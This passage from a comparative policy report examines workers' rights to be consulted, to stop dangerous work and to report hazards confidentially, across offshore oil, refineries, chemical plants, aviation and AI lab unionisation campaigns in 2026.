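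The companies were better at setting up the required bodies than at consulting them. Safety committees generally complied on 35 of the 41 installations. But in 13 instances representatives felt that the company had informed them rather than consulted them, and in 10 others they said it had consulted them but could do it better. If each instance was a different installation, representatives on more than half of the 41 had some complaint about consultation. These are impressions, not a count of decisions made without consultation, but the representatives are best placed to know whether anyone asked for their views.

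The head of HSE's offshore division called the results encouraging. The RMT, a union that represents offshore workers, took them as proof that the industry was "fundamentally failing" to involve its workforce. The union's verdict was too sweeping for the regulations as a whole, since most companies had clearly not ignored the law. It was more accurate on consultation, because HSE concluded in its report that companies "often failed" to involve representatives, more than twenty years after the regulations came into force.

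Representatives did not always use their rights. *Many offshore firms still fail consult workers* (2011), from the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, notes that HSE also found "limited use of powers". Lack of training may be one reason, since inspectors met several representatives who had not received even the basic course. A government-commissioned panel that reviewed the offshore regime after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster also called for better training, according to SHP's *"Improve safety reps' training", experts tell offshore industry*.

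These problems have persisted. In *The offshore installations (safety representatives and safety committee) regulations 1989*, guidance for its inspectors updated in July 2024, HSE noted that consultation on changes to safety cases "has not always been carried out effectively". It was also concerned that representatives, particularly contractors, might not get enough time off for the role. Now that crews are smaller, contractors may have nobody to cover for them, which would make it harder to use the rights they formally share with other workers.

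There are some signs of improvement. HSE's *Process safety leadership of offshore operators* (2025) describes its inspections of a sample of production operators between January 2022 and October 2024. HSE reported developments in workforce engagement and in companies' use of elected representatives when it announced the findings. But it was describing the results of its own programme, and "developments" is too vague to compare with the figures from 2010.

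### Confidential reports to the offshore regulator

The European Union's *Directive 2013/30/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), on the safety of offshore oil and gas operations, lets workers report safety concerns without going through the company. Article 22, *Confidential reporting of safety concerns*, requires each member state's regulator to set up a system for receiving confidential reports "from any source" and to investigate them without revealing who was involved.

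The company must tell its employees and contractors how to use the reporting system, and mention it in relevant training and notices. Workers can report environmental concerns as well as safety concerns, including dangers that threaten nobody on the platform.

Article 22 does not provide leniency for people who report their own mistakes, and it does not require the regulator to reply to them or share lessons with other companies. A separate EU directive protects whistleblowers from retaliation.

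### The European and US duties compared

The European duties differ from one another almost as much as they differ from the American one.

| | US process safety standard | Seveso, Article 12 | Framework Directive | British offshore regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Hazard analyses and the development of the standard's other elements | Internal emergency plans at upper-tier sites | All questions of safety and health at work | The safety case, new technology and measures that may substantially affect safety |
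| Timing | While preparing and carrying out hazard analyses, and while developing the other elements | While drawing up the plan | In advance and in good time, for measures that may substantially affect safety | In good time, and again when the safety case changes |
| Contractors | Those doing comparable work, under OSHA's 1993 clarifications | Long-term relevant personnel | Mainly through their own employer, with whom the site must share information | Everyone on the installation except the manager and very short-term visitors |
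| If workers object | Complaint to OSHA, and written reasons if the employer rejects a hazard analysis team's recommendation | No remedy in the article itself | Appeal to the safety authority | Representations to the manager and direct contact with inspectors |

Europe has the better rule on timing, because the Framework Directive clearly covers individual decisions. The offshore regulations deal best with contractors, because they give contractors a vote instead of relying on the operator to seek them out.

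The US standard is stricter about hazard analysis because it requires an employer to have documented grounds for rejecting the team's recommendations. Neither Article 12 of Seveso nor the Framework Directive requires an employer to explain why it rejected workers' advice, although national law may. A worker in Europe may hear about a plan to buy a new relief valve earlier than a worker in the US would, and in time to object, but may never learn why the company rejected the objection.

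## Who speaks for the workforce

Rules that require companies to consult their workforce differ on how its representatives are chosen. The British offshore regulations give almost everyone on an installation a vote for a safety representative. The US process safety standard refers to "employees and their representatives", but does not specify how a plant without a union should choose the representatives. If management chooses them, it may hear only from people who agree with it.

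### Five kinds of counterpart

An individual employee knows the job firsthand and needs no mandate to speak. The pump operator from the Ciniza example can tell a supervisor about a leaking seal within minutes. But the operator speaks for only one person, and management can treat the tenth complaint about the seals the same way it treated the first.

An American employer must negotiate with a recognised union over working conditions, including safety, and the union can enforce the resulting contract. The union can also hire its own engineers, compare one plant with another and call a strike. Gruenberg (2026) reports in *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant 'safety' plans* that the United Steelworkers' refinery members once struck after companies refused to discuss process safety in national negotiations. Pilots' unions help run their airlines' reporting programmes. However, a union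 also has other priorities and may trade a safety demand for higher pay.

An elected safety representative's role carries its own powers, such as the offshore representatives' right to inspect the installation. Management cannot replace a representative who becomes difficult, and workers can vote out one who is too compliant. But the representative cannot negotiate a contract and has to rely on persuasion or the regulator.

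A joint safety committee brings workers together with managers who can approve spending. The committee can usually only make recommendations, but it meets regularly, so members can ask what happened to a repair that someone promised months earlier.

The person management picks may be the best engineer on the site, and management may show them a plan before it is ready to tell anyone else. Both are useful on a hazard analysis team. But this person has no mandate from other workers, and management can pick someone else next time.

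### Committees in US workplaces without a union

Only about 6 per cent of private-sector workers in the US belong to a union. An employee committee is the obvious substitute for the rest, but section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act forbids employers from dominating a "labor organization", interfering with its formation or administration, or supporting it financially. Congress passed this provision in 1935 because companies were setting up their own unions to keep independent ones out, as FindLaw's *Employee Participation Programs Put Employers At Risk* explains.

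The Act defines a labour organisation very broadly, covering any employee committee that exists, even partly, to deal with the employer about grievances, pay, hours or conditions of work. In 1959 the U.S. Supreme Court applied this definition to committees that a company had organised at its plants, which handled grievances and made proposals on subjects from seniority to sick leave. The committees did not have to bargain formally to meet the definition.

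The best-known modern case concerns Electromation, a non-union manufacturer of electrical components in Indiana. In 1989, after employees complained about attendance and pay policies, the company set up "action committees" of employees and managers on subjects such as attendance bonuses and smoking. Management chose the subjects and decided how many employees could sit on each committee. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act, ruled that the committees were labour organisations and that the company had unlawfully dominated them. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1994.

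The Board applied the same reasoning to safety in 1993, in a case about a unionised du Pont chemical plant in New Jersey. It found that du Pont dominated several safety committees, which decided by consensus, so managers could block any proposal. It allowed the company's day-long safety conferences, where employees shared experiences and ideas but did not make proposals as a group.

Under these rulings, a non-union plant that consults workers through a committee it created may comply with OSHA's process safety standard but break the Board's rules. Under OSHA's 1993 clarifications, an employer consults workers by eliciting their concerns and responding to them. The Board finds that a committee "deals with" an employer when it repeatedly makes proposals and management accepts or rejects them.

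Suppose a refinery without a union wants its operators' help with leaking pumps, including the staffing and protective equipment needed to repair them safely.

| Arrangement | Lawful under section 8(a)(2)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Management picks six operators, sets their agenda and accepts or rejects their proposals | No | The committee deals with the employer, which controls it |
| Management holds an open meeting and collects individual suggestions | Yes | Nobody makes proposals on behalf of a group |
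| Management gives a committee of operators the authority to order repairs | Probably | The committee makes management decisions instead of proposing them |
| Operators form a committee, elect its members and set its agenda | Yes | The committee may deal with the employer because the employer does not control it |

In 2001 the Board accepted something like the third arrangement at a Crown Cork & Seal can factory in Texas, where employee teams had real authority over production and safety. The fourth arrangement is the best substitute for a union, but employees have to organise the committee themselves. The employer may let them confer with management during paid hours, but cannot finance or run the committee.

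A hazard analysis team is harder to classify. Its members carry out a technical study and do not obviously represent anyone, and the Board left open in *Electromation* whether a group must represent other employees to be a labour organisation.

Employers sometimes exaggerate the danger of Section 8(a)(2). It does not stop them from talking to individual workers, and the usual penalty is an order to disband the committee, not a fine. In 1996, Congress passed a bill to relax the rule, but President Clinton vetoed it.

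The Act also excludes supervisors, which broadly means people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline or direct others on the employer's behalf. It therefore does not protect a shift supervisor who complains about the pump, even though the supervisor may know as much about it as the operator.

### What section 7 protects

Section 7 of the same Act gives employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled for seven non-union workers whose employer had sacked them for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop. The workers had not first made a specific demand, and the Court did not consider whether walking out was wise.

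Section 7 therefore protects three operators who jointly write to the refinery manager about the danger from the seals. It generally doesn't protect an operator with a purely personal complaint, although it can protect one who speaks for colleagues or tries to get them to act together.

The subject of the complaint also matters, because section 7 covers people's interests as employees. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a labour dispute with their station, had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but did not mention the dispute. Employees who publicly criticise a product as dangerous to customers, without connecting the danger to their own work, run a similar risk.

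### The dispute over California's refineries

Even where workers have a union, someone still has to choose who takes part. California adopted its own process safety rule for refineries in 2017, after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. The rule lets a union select the employees who join process safety teams and help to plan the overall programme. A union's representative may come from its local or international organisation and need not work at the refinery. At a refinery without a union, employees designate a representative who is "on-site and qualified for the task".

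The Western States Petroleum Association, the refiners' trade group, filed two lawsuits on 9 July 2019. In state court it argued that parts of the rule did not meet California's legal requirements for regulations. In federal court it argued that the rule's provisions on employee representatives interfered with labour relations, which federal law governs. Its *WSPA v OSHSB Federal Complaint* objected that a union could send an unqualified outsider into a safety review, while non-union representatives had to be qualified and work on site.

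According to the United Steelworkers' *California Regulators Fine Refiners for Not Involving Workers in Process Safety Management*, refiners such as Andeavor withheld documents, demanded confidentiality agreements from union officials and kept workers selected by the union out of safety planning. This is the union's account, but it suggests that the right to choose participants mattered to both sides.

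The association and the state agencies settled in September 2024. The association then dropped both cases, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, so neither court gave a final judgment on who may select workers. The Steelworkers had joined the litigation to defend the rule but were not a party to the settlement. Their lawyers refused to sign it, according to Inside Climate News' *'Secret Deal' in California Would Weaken Regulations for Oil Refineries*.

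The *Settlement Agreement* (2024) required Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, to propose and support specific amendments. These would still have let a union select the employee representative, but only from qualified employees on the site. For process safety teams, they would have replaced the union's right of selection with the method in the company's written participation plan. They would also have defined "effective participation" as advance notice of an activity and consideration of participants' input.

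The text of the deal does not support Gruenberg's claim, in the pro-labour outlet People's World, that it would have barred union representatives and other workers from safety reviews. A commentary in CalMatters (2026) was more accurate in warning that executives could handpick participants. The company would have had to consult employees on its participation plan, but it would have written the plan itself.

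The refiners had a reasonable point about qualifications, because someone who cannot follow a technical review can contribute little to it. Requiring union nominees to be qualified would have addressed this. The amendments went much further and ended the union's right to choose team members. That right matters more than a say in who gets consulted, because a team's recommendation is harder for an employer to reject.

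Legislators tried to protect the existing arrangement by writing it into law. Their bill, SB 966, would have kept the union's right of selection. Where there was no union, the employer would have had to consult employees when setting up selection procedures. LAist reported that the state's finance department opposed the bill, citing extra costs and the risk of further litigation. The California Legislature moved the bill to the inactive file on 31 August 2026.

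On 18 September the state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board unanimously rejected the amendments, leaving the 2017 rule in place, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Board Rejects Changes to Refinery Worker Safety Rules* (2026). The rejection did not breach the settlement, because Cal/OSHA had promised its own support but not the board's approval. The union has won for now, but the association kept its right to sue again, and the settlement pauses the limitation period on its old claims until September 2028.

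### Whether representation makes workplaces safer

Some of the best evidence on unions comes from American coal mines. Alison Morantz's *Coal Mine Safety* (2013) compared union and non-union underground mines from 1993 to 2010, adjusting for differences such as mine size. Unionisation was associated with 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths.

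Union mines also reported more injuries in total. Morantz suggests that union miners report minor injuries more readily, so the study relies on deaths and traumatic injuries, which are harder to hide. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot rule out other differences between the mines, because unions were not assigned to them at random. A mine that has kept its union for decades may also have older customs, more experienced miners or different managers. The range for deaths is wide, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Earlier research on the 1970s and 1980s had found no evidence that unions made mines safer.

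The British evidence deals more directly with who sits on a committee. Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995), in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, used a 1990 survey of manufacturing workplaces. Workplaces where unions appointed all the employee members of a joint committee had on average 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than those where management alone decided on safety. The survey covered only one point in time, so the difference might have arisen because good managers were more willing to accept such committees. Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2007) reanalysed the survey and also found an advantage for committees with at least some members chosen by unions.

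A newer American study, *Labor Unions and Occupational Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2022), examined manufacturing sites before and after votes on whether to unionise. Accident rates were fairly stable before the votes and fell afterwards, mainly because there were fewer injuries that led to time off or a change of duties. Comparing each site with its own past gives better evidence of cause than data from a single point in time. But a union changes pay, staff turnover and discipline as well as safety representation, and the study cannot show which of these mattered.

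These studies make it fairly likely that independent representation reduces ordinary injuries, but they give much less reason to think it reduces explosions. Worker representatives can often see a missing guard or a slippery floor, but not the hydrogen damage inside the steel at Anacortes. Unions represented workers at both Anacortes and Texas City, and the disasters still happened. But the Upper Big Branch coal mine, where an explosion killed 29 people in 2010, had no union. These cases are too few to show whether representation helps prevent explosions.

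Statistics are unlikely to settle it either. Suppose a plant has one catastrophe per 1,000 years of operation, and representation halves the risk. A study would need roughly 47,000 plant-years with representation and as many without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. An industry of 130 plants, about the number of refineries in the US, would take more than 700 years to produce that much data. Researchers could learn more from leaks, overdue inspections and unanswered hazard reports, which are common enough to analyse and closer to the causes of a disaster.

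### Representation at AI labs in late 2026

Google DeepMind in London has come closest to formal representation. In May 2026, Communication Workers Union members there voted on whether to seek recognition, and 98 per cent of those voting were in favour. Only union members were balloted, according to Computer Weekly. The union and Unite, another union, then asked Google to recognise them for around 1,000 staff, according to Fortune (2026). Google refused but offered talks through Acas, a public conciliation service.

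The talks produced no agreement. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that rules on recognition disputes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. They asked the committee to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot, whose result would bind the company. Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to both supporters and opponents of a union and had acted in good faith. On 1 December Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the vote was still to come and that it concerned 1,200 staff.

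The campaign is mainly about military contracts, not skipped tests or dangerous capabilities. The organisers want the right to refuse some projects on ethical grounds and, in an email to colleagues, asked for "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". Recognition may not give them either. Steinhorn says management argues that staff could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. That is close to the British statutory minimum of pay, hours and holidays, although a company can agree to bargain over more.

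A recognised union could also appoint safety representatives under British regulations from 1977, which the campaign has hardly mentioned. These representatives would have the right to inspect the workplace and be consulted. Employers without a recognised union must already consult staff on health and safety, but may do so directly instead of through elected representatives. Like the Framework Directive, both duties to consult cover only safety at work.

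Google staff are organising elsewhere too. After a change in British law, the company agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters after a change*). In the US, union leaders delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures to Google's chief executive in July (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*). The petition concerned job security, and a petition does not oblige a company to negotiate.

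Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a publicly known recognised union. The DeepMind organisers hope that staff at both will copy their approach in Britain. One of them told Steinhorn that some Anthropic employees support the idea of organising, partly because they worry about concentrated power in the company. This is one anonymous remark by someone at a competitor, so it is weak evidence of a movement.

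In Europe, works councils could also represent the workforce. These are elected staff bodies with legal rights to information and consultation. French companies with at least 11 employees must hold elections for a staff committee, and employees in Germany can elect a works council at any workplace with at least five. Such a body could represent an American lab's staff in Paris or Munich, but not the researchers in San Francisco who train the model.

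A US lab could also create a staff council to discuss whether a model is safe to release. If the council kept to that subject, it would arguably not deal with "conditions of work", so section 8(a)(2) would not prohibit it. For much the same reason, section 7 might not protect staff who protested together about a release. They would have a stronger claim to protection if they objected that release deadlines were forcing them to work through the night. But a management-run council that took up that complaint could become an unlawful labour organisation. Research leads who supervise others would probably fall outside the Act, even if they knew the model best.

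## The right to stop work and to get an answer

A company can consult its workers properly and still keep running a process they think is dangerous. A few American rules go further than consultation, and either give workers some power to halt the work or require management to answer a warning in writing by a deadline.

### Refusing dangerous work

The Occupational Safety and Health Act does not expressly let workers refuse a dangerous task. OSHA created a limited right to do so in a 1973 regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12, but under that regulation workers have no general right to walk off the job because conditions may be unsafe.

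The regulation protects an employee who refuses work in good faith and has no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person in the same position would have to see a real threat of death or serious injury, and there must be too little time to remove the danger through the usual channels, such as an OSHA inspection. Where possible, the employee must also have asked the employer to correct the danger, without success.

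The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Maintenance workers at a Whirlpool plant in Ohio had to step onto a wire screen, about twenty feet above the floor, that caught parts falling from a conveyor. In June 1974 one of them fell through it and died. Twelve days later, two colleagues refused to go onto the screen. They had already complained to management and asked the safety director how to reach OSHA. Their foreman sent them to the personnel office, which sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and both received written reprimands. The Court noted that employees who rely on the regulation risk dismissal if a court later finds that they acted unreasonably, and that the regulation does not require employers to pay people for work they refuse to do.

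A slow drip from the Ciniza pump would not justify refusing to work, because there would be time to call an inspector. Even a justified refusal only removes the operator from danger. The pump keeps running, and the supervisor can ask someone else to do the job. The right would also be of little use to someone at an AI lab who wanted to halt a model release, because it covers only danger to the employee who refuses.

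### The refinery rules in California and Washington

California's 2017 refinery rule grants three separate powers, according to the Legislature's analysis of SB 966, a failed bill that would have written the rule's protections into statute. Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Any employee may also recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut down all or part of a process because of a process safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge may order the shutdown.

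The right to refuse is broader than the federal one because the worker does not have to show that there was no time for an inspection. The right to recommend a shutdown covers hazards to other people, including neighbours. The worker can make the recommendation directly to the operator in charge instead of going through several layers of management, but the operator does not have to agree.

Workers may report hazards anonymously, and the employer must reply in writing within 30 calendar days to any written hazard report from an employee, a contractor or their representatives. This is stricter than OSHA's 1993 clarifications on consultation, which allow an oral reply and set no deadline. Under this rule, if the Ciniza operator had written a report after the third seal failure, management would have had to give its explanation in writing within 30 days, possibly before many of the year's 23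 work orders. Replying to an anonymous report is harder, but management could post its reply where the whole unit would see it.

The deadline applies only to the reply, so "We will look at this during the next maintenance shutdown" would meet it. That answer would at least give the operator something to show an inspector, and it would make it harder for a manager to claim later that nobody had mentioned the seals.

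Washington based its rule on California's. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries worked on the text with Cal/OSHA and local refineries, and said it had not updated its previous rule in almost 30 years. Insurance Journal's *Washington State's New Safety Management Rules for Petroleum Workers* (2024) links the change to two refinery disasters, the 1998 Equilon accident, which killed six workers, and the 2010 explosion at Anacortes. The new rule took effect on 27 December 2024. The Washington State Legislature's *WAC 296-67-315* gave refineries 90 days from that date to develop stop-work procedures in consultation with employees and their representatives.

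Washington State provides the same powers to recommend and order a shutdown as California, along with the same anonymous reporting and 30-day reply. It also expressly protects employees who use their stop-work authority from intimidation, retaliation and discrimination.

Under Washington's final rule, most workers can only refuse their own task or recommend a shutdown, but both supporters and opponents have exaggerated what the state did. BlueGreen Alliance's *Washington Department of Labor and Industries Issues Long Overdue Protections* (2024), a statement by a coalition of unions and environmental groups, describes the rule as letting every worker, including contractors, halt work that might seriously hurt someone. Ogletree, a law firm that represents employers, asked whether an earlier draft meant "the End of Management Control". That seems unlikely under the final rule, since the operator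 in charge of a unit was already running it.

### The EPA's 2024 rule

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates many of the same plants as OSHA through its Risk Management Program, which is meant to protect the surrounding public as well as workers. In March 2024, the EPA added worker participation duties to the program. According to Stein, the rule covers more than 10,000 facilities, so it could have extended something like the refinery rules to much of the chemical industry.

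The stop-work provision applies only to Program 3, the strictest tier. A process covered by both the EPA's programme and OSHA's process safety standard belongs to this tier unless it qualifies for the lightest one. To qualify, it must meet several conditions, including that a worst-case release would not reach the public. Under the main section, 40 CFR 68.83 (reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, 2024), employees who know the process, and their representatives, may recommend a full or partial shutdown to the operator in charge if there is potential for a catastrophic release. The next clause, read literally, gives those employees the authority to "allow" a qualified operator to shut the process down, though the EPA evidently meant that the operator may shut it down.

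Employees may report an unaddressed hazard, an unreported accident or any other breach of the programme to the company, the EPA or both. They may report anonymously. The company does not have to reply to the reports it receives, but it must keep a record of each one for three years. The EPA also required companies to consult knowledgeable employees on how to resolve the recommendations of hazard analyses, audits and incident investigations, which OSHA's standard does not expressly require.

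| | California refineries | Washington refineries | EPA's 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may recommend a shutdown | Any employee or contractor's employee | Any employee or contractor's employee | Employees who know the process, and their representatives |
| Who may order it | The qualified operator in charge | The qualified operator in charge | The qualified operator in charge |
| Anonymous hazard reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the company or the EPA |
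| Written reply | Within 30 calendar days | Within 30 calendar days | Not required |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | In force | Compliance not due until May 2027; repeal proposed |

### The proposal to repeal it

On 24 February 2026 the EPA proposed to rescind the stop-work provision, the reporting process, the consultation on recommendations and a requirement to train employees on the participation plan. The proposal would keep an annual notice telling employees that the plan exists and where to find it.

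EPA's general reason, in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), is that protecting workers is mainly OSHA's job and that EPA's rules should match OSHA's. EPA also argues that each provision is redundant. Employees can already report violations through EPA's website, and the Clean Air Act protects them from retaliation. Hazard analysis teams already include someone who knows the process, so their recommendations should already reflect employees' knowledge. As for stop-work authority, plants must already have emergency shutdown procedures and name a qualified operator to carry them out.

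The last argument is fairly strong. When the EPA adopted the provision in 2024, it said it intended companies to document existing authorities in the participation plan, not to create new ones. Haynes Boone's *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules*, a law firm's summary, calls the loss of stop-work authority "particularly notable" because the provision empowered frontline workers to halt operations. On the EPA's reading, the provision did much less than that. Still, workers are unlikely to use an authority they don't know about, and writing it into the plan would have taken little effort.

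The argument about recommendations is weaker. A hazard analysis team may include an experienced operator, but the 2024 duty covered the stage after the team finishes, when management decides what to fix, postpone or reject.

The EPA also objects that it knows of no information showing that consultation on recommendations has affected safety. This lack of evidence is to be expected, because no plant has had to comply with the new duty. eCFR's *§ 68.10 Applicability* gives the deadline for the 2024 participation provisions as 10 May 2027. If the provisions took effect, there would probably be enough accidents to study. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the repeal, counts more than 2,800 reported incidents at covered facilities since 2004, or roughly 130 a year, in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. Researchers could compare plants before and after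 the deadline, though other changes in the 2024 rule would complicate the comparison.

According to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux Again* (2026), some states and industry groups challenged the rule in court in May 2024, and some industry groups asked the EPA to reconsider it. These challenges were to the rule as a whole. Some commenters on participation had worried that employees would file unverified reports of violations, which was one reason the EPA added the training requirement.

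Unions have generally wanted more of these rights. Stein cites a 2022 United Steelworkers guide to bargaining for stop-work authority, which a union can write into its contract without waiting for a regulator. She also cites joint comments on the EPA's proposal from a group of unions including the Communications Workers of America. She herself criticises the proposal for dismantling almost the entire 2024 rule.

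The EPA has suggested some compromises. One would keep a reporting process inside the company and rely on the EPA's existing channels for reports to the agency. Another would require the participation plan to include information for employees about those channels, and a third would require operators' initial training to cover imminent operational risks.

The repeal was still a proposal when Earthjustice wrote about it on 24 September 2026. Whatever the EPA decides, the new duties do not yet bind any plant as of December 2026, because the deadline is five months away. The older federal duties to consult workers and give them access to documents still apply. Outside California and Washington, a refinery worker who wants to stop a process therefore depends mostly on the limited right to refuse, any union contract, and company policy.

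### The Chevron Richmond fire

Chevron had such a policy at its refinery in Richmond, California. On the afternoon of 6 August 2012, an operator there found a small leak from an insulated pipe carrying hot oil out of a crude oil distillation column. No valve separated the column from the leak, so isolating the pipe required shutting down the whole unit.

On paper, Chevron's stop-work programme gave all employees the authority to call for a shutdown, according to the CSB, which investigated the fire. Instead, operators, supervisors, inspectors and the refinery's own firefighters gathered at the pipe and tried to find the source of the leak while the unit kept running. The firefighters stripped away insulation, and a small fire broke out. They put it out, but the leak then got worse. By the time the company decided to shut down the unit, it had only minutes left to do it.

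The pipe ruptured about two and a half hours after the operator found the leak. A cloud of hot vapour engulfed 19 employees and then caught fire. All of them escaped, six with minor injuries. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment, mostly for breathing problems and similar complaints.

The people at the pipe seem to have misjudged how badly it was damaged. Sulphur compounds in the oil had corroded away about 90 per cent of the wall's thickness near the rupture, but from outside the leak looked like a local defect that a clamp might fix. This was partly because Chevron had not acted effectively on earlier advice. Over the previous ten years, Chevron personnel who understood this type of corrosion had recommended at least six times that the company inspect the piping more thoroughly or replace it with a better material.

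The stop-work programme was also weaker than it looked. The CSB cited surveys showing that the refinery's employees became less willing to use their stop-work authority between 2008 and 2010. It suggested that such programmes fail because workers may think someone more senior should decide, may not want to delay the job, or may fear reprisals. Workers are especially likely to leave the decision to someone more senior when managers are standing at the same pipe. If everyone present has the authority to stop work, each of them can take the others' silence as a sign that it is safe to continue.

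California's later rule addresses part of this by naming one operator who may order the shutdown and letting anyone else recommend it. But Chevron's policy was already at least as broad, so a legal right alone might not have changed much that afternoon. A fixed instruction to shut down whenever a leak of hot flammable liquid cannot be isolated might have helped more, because nobody would have had to challenge a superior to follow it. A duty to reply could have helped years earlier by requiring managers to give the corrosion specialists a written reason for leaving the pipe in place, although that reason might have been a poor one.

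### Production pressure and hasty shutdowns

Workers can face production pressure even when no manager orders them to ignore a danger. This is because shutting down a refinery unit has a large, immediate and visible cost, while nobody gets credit for preventing an accident, since it never happens.

Suppose a shutdown costs $2 million and the accident it might prevent would cost $1 billion. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of the accident is above 1 in 500. If operators stopped whenever the chance was just above that, nearly all their shutdowns would seem wasteful in hindsight. A company that criticises people for those false alarms will teach them to wait for proof, and at Richmond the proof came when the pipe was about to burst. Protection from retaliation therefore has to cover reasonable stops that turn out to be unnecessary.

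The main argument against making shutdowns easier is that they are dangerous too. Stopping a refinery unit changes temperatures and pressures throughout the equipment, and operators then have to start it again. The exchanger at Anacortes burst during a restart, and the Texas City explosion also happened during a startup. A worker who closes the wrong valve in a hurry could cause the release they were trying to prevent.

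This is a good reason not to let everyone operate the controls, and none of the three rules allows that. They leave the shutdown to a qualified operator, and the EPA's text requires that operator to follow the plant's written procedures. The same concern is a much weaker reason to stop people from recommending a shutdown, since the operator can still choose a slower or partial one.

It is an even weaker reason for keeping people next to the hazard, because pulling the crew back from a leaking pipe does not disturb the process. At Richmond, pulling the crew back would not have protected the neighbours from the smoke, but it could have kept most of the 19 employees out of the vapour cloud while the managers decided what to do.

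## Confidential reporting in aviation

Stopping work helps only when somebody notices a danger in time. In aviation, often the only person who knows about a mistake is the one who made it, such as a pilot who misread an altitude or a mechanic who tightened a bolt to the wrong torque. Confidential reporting lets that person tell someone who can use the information and will not pass on the reporter's name.

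An airline mechanic in the US may have three separate places to send a confidential report. European law creates a fourth system, which combines compulsory and voluntary reports. Different organisations hold the reports in these systems and have different powers to act on them, though people often treat the systems as one.

| System | Basis | Who holds the report | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
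| Internal company system (US) | Federal regulation | The company | Correct the problem, or decide not to |
| Aviation Safety Action Program (US) | Voluntary agreement between company, regulator and usually a union | The company's programme manager, who shares it with a joint committee | Decide how to treat the reporter, and recommend changes to the company |
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (US) | Agreement between NASA and the regulator | NASA | Remove the name, warn others and publish |
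| Occurrence reporting (EU) | EU regulation | Designated people at the company, then a public authority | The company must analyse it, and the authority can require more action |

### The system every airline must run

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first required airlines to have safety management systems in 2015, in part 5 of its regulations. Section 5.71(a)(7), as it stands in eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015), requires a confidential system in which employees can propose solutions and report hazards, issues, concerns, occurrences and incidents "without concern of reprisal for reporting". The list is broad enough that a mechanic who thinks a new procedure makes mistakes more likely could report it without having seen anything go wrong.

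The duty covers scheduled airlines, commuter and charter operators, commercial air tours and certain manufacturers. Airlines had until 28 May 2025 to update their existing systems to meet the FAA's 2024 amendments, and most of the other companies have until 28 May 2027. The duty does not cover independent repair shops, although airlines send them a lot of maintenance work, so mechanics there have no right under part 5 to a reporting system at work.

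Each company must have a written policy on what employees should report, and another that defines unacceptable behaviour and the conditions for discipline. It must analyse the reports along with its audits, investigations and other safety data. When it finds a new hazard in this data, it must assess the risk, develop any controls it needs and judge whether they will be enough before introducing them.

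Section 5.71 leaves much of the reporting system's design to the company. It does not define "confidential" or limit who may see a reporter's name. It sets no deadline for dealing with a report, does not require a reply to the reporter, and does not oblige the company to consult its staff on how the system should work. An airline could design and run the system without involving a union or an elected representative. Part 5 defines a safety management system as a "top-down" approach.

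*Safety Management Systems* (2024), the FAA's final rule, responds to objections from some companies to the 2024 amendments. The National Air Transportation Association argued that confidentiality becomes unachievable as a business gets smaller. The FAA conceded that absolute confidentiality is not always possible in a small company, but thought that even a small one could adopt formal policies on confidentiality and reprisals. It exempted only operators whose only pilot does all the safety work.

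Others feared that the words "without concern of reprisal" would stop them from acting on malicious conduct revealed in a report. The FAA replied that the separate policy on discipline still applies, so a company may punish someone who wilfully disregards its procedures. The agency also said that the words only made explicit what it had intended since 2015.

### Summaries for the regulator after the 737 MAX

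Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 27 December 2020, which required manufacturers to have safety management systems with confidential reporting and the FAA to collect summaries of the reports at least twice a year.

Section 5.71(c) puts this into effect for companies, such as Boeing, that hold both a type certificate (which approves an aircraft, engine or propeller design) and a production certificate for the same product. Every six months, these companies must send the FAA a summary of the confidential reports they have received. Airlines do not have to send summaries. Existing manufacturers have until 28 May 2027 to set up their systems, so some may not be sending summaries yet.

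The summaries let the regulator see what a manufacturer's staff are worried about without waiting for one of them to become a whistleblower. However, the manufacturer writes the summary, and the regulation does not specify how detailed it must be. A summary that read "Eleven reports about production pressure" might comply, but an inspector would learn little from it beyond where to start asking questions.

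Commenters warned that employees might hesitate to raise issues if they thought a regulator would scrutinise them personally. The FAA answered that the law protects the summaries from public disclosure and that they should not contain confidential information. Protection from public disclosure does not address the concern, because these employees would fear scrutiny by the FAA itself. Keeping confidential information out of the summaries is a better answer, since the FAA could not pursue individual employees from a summary without names or identifying details.

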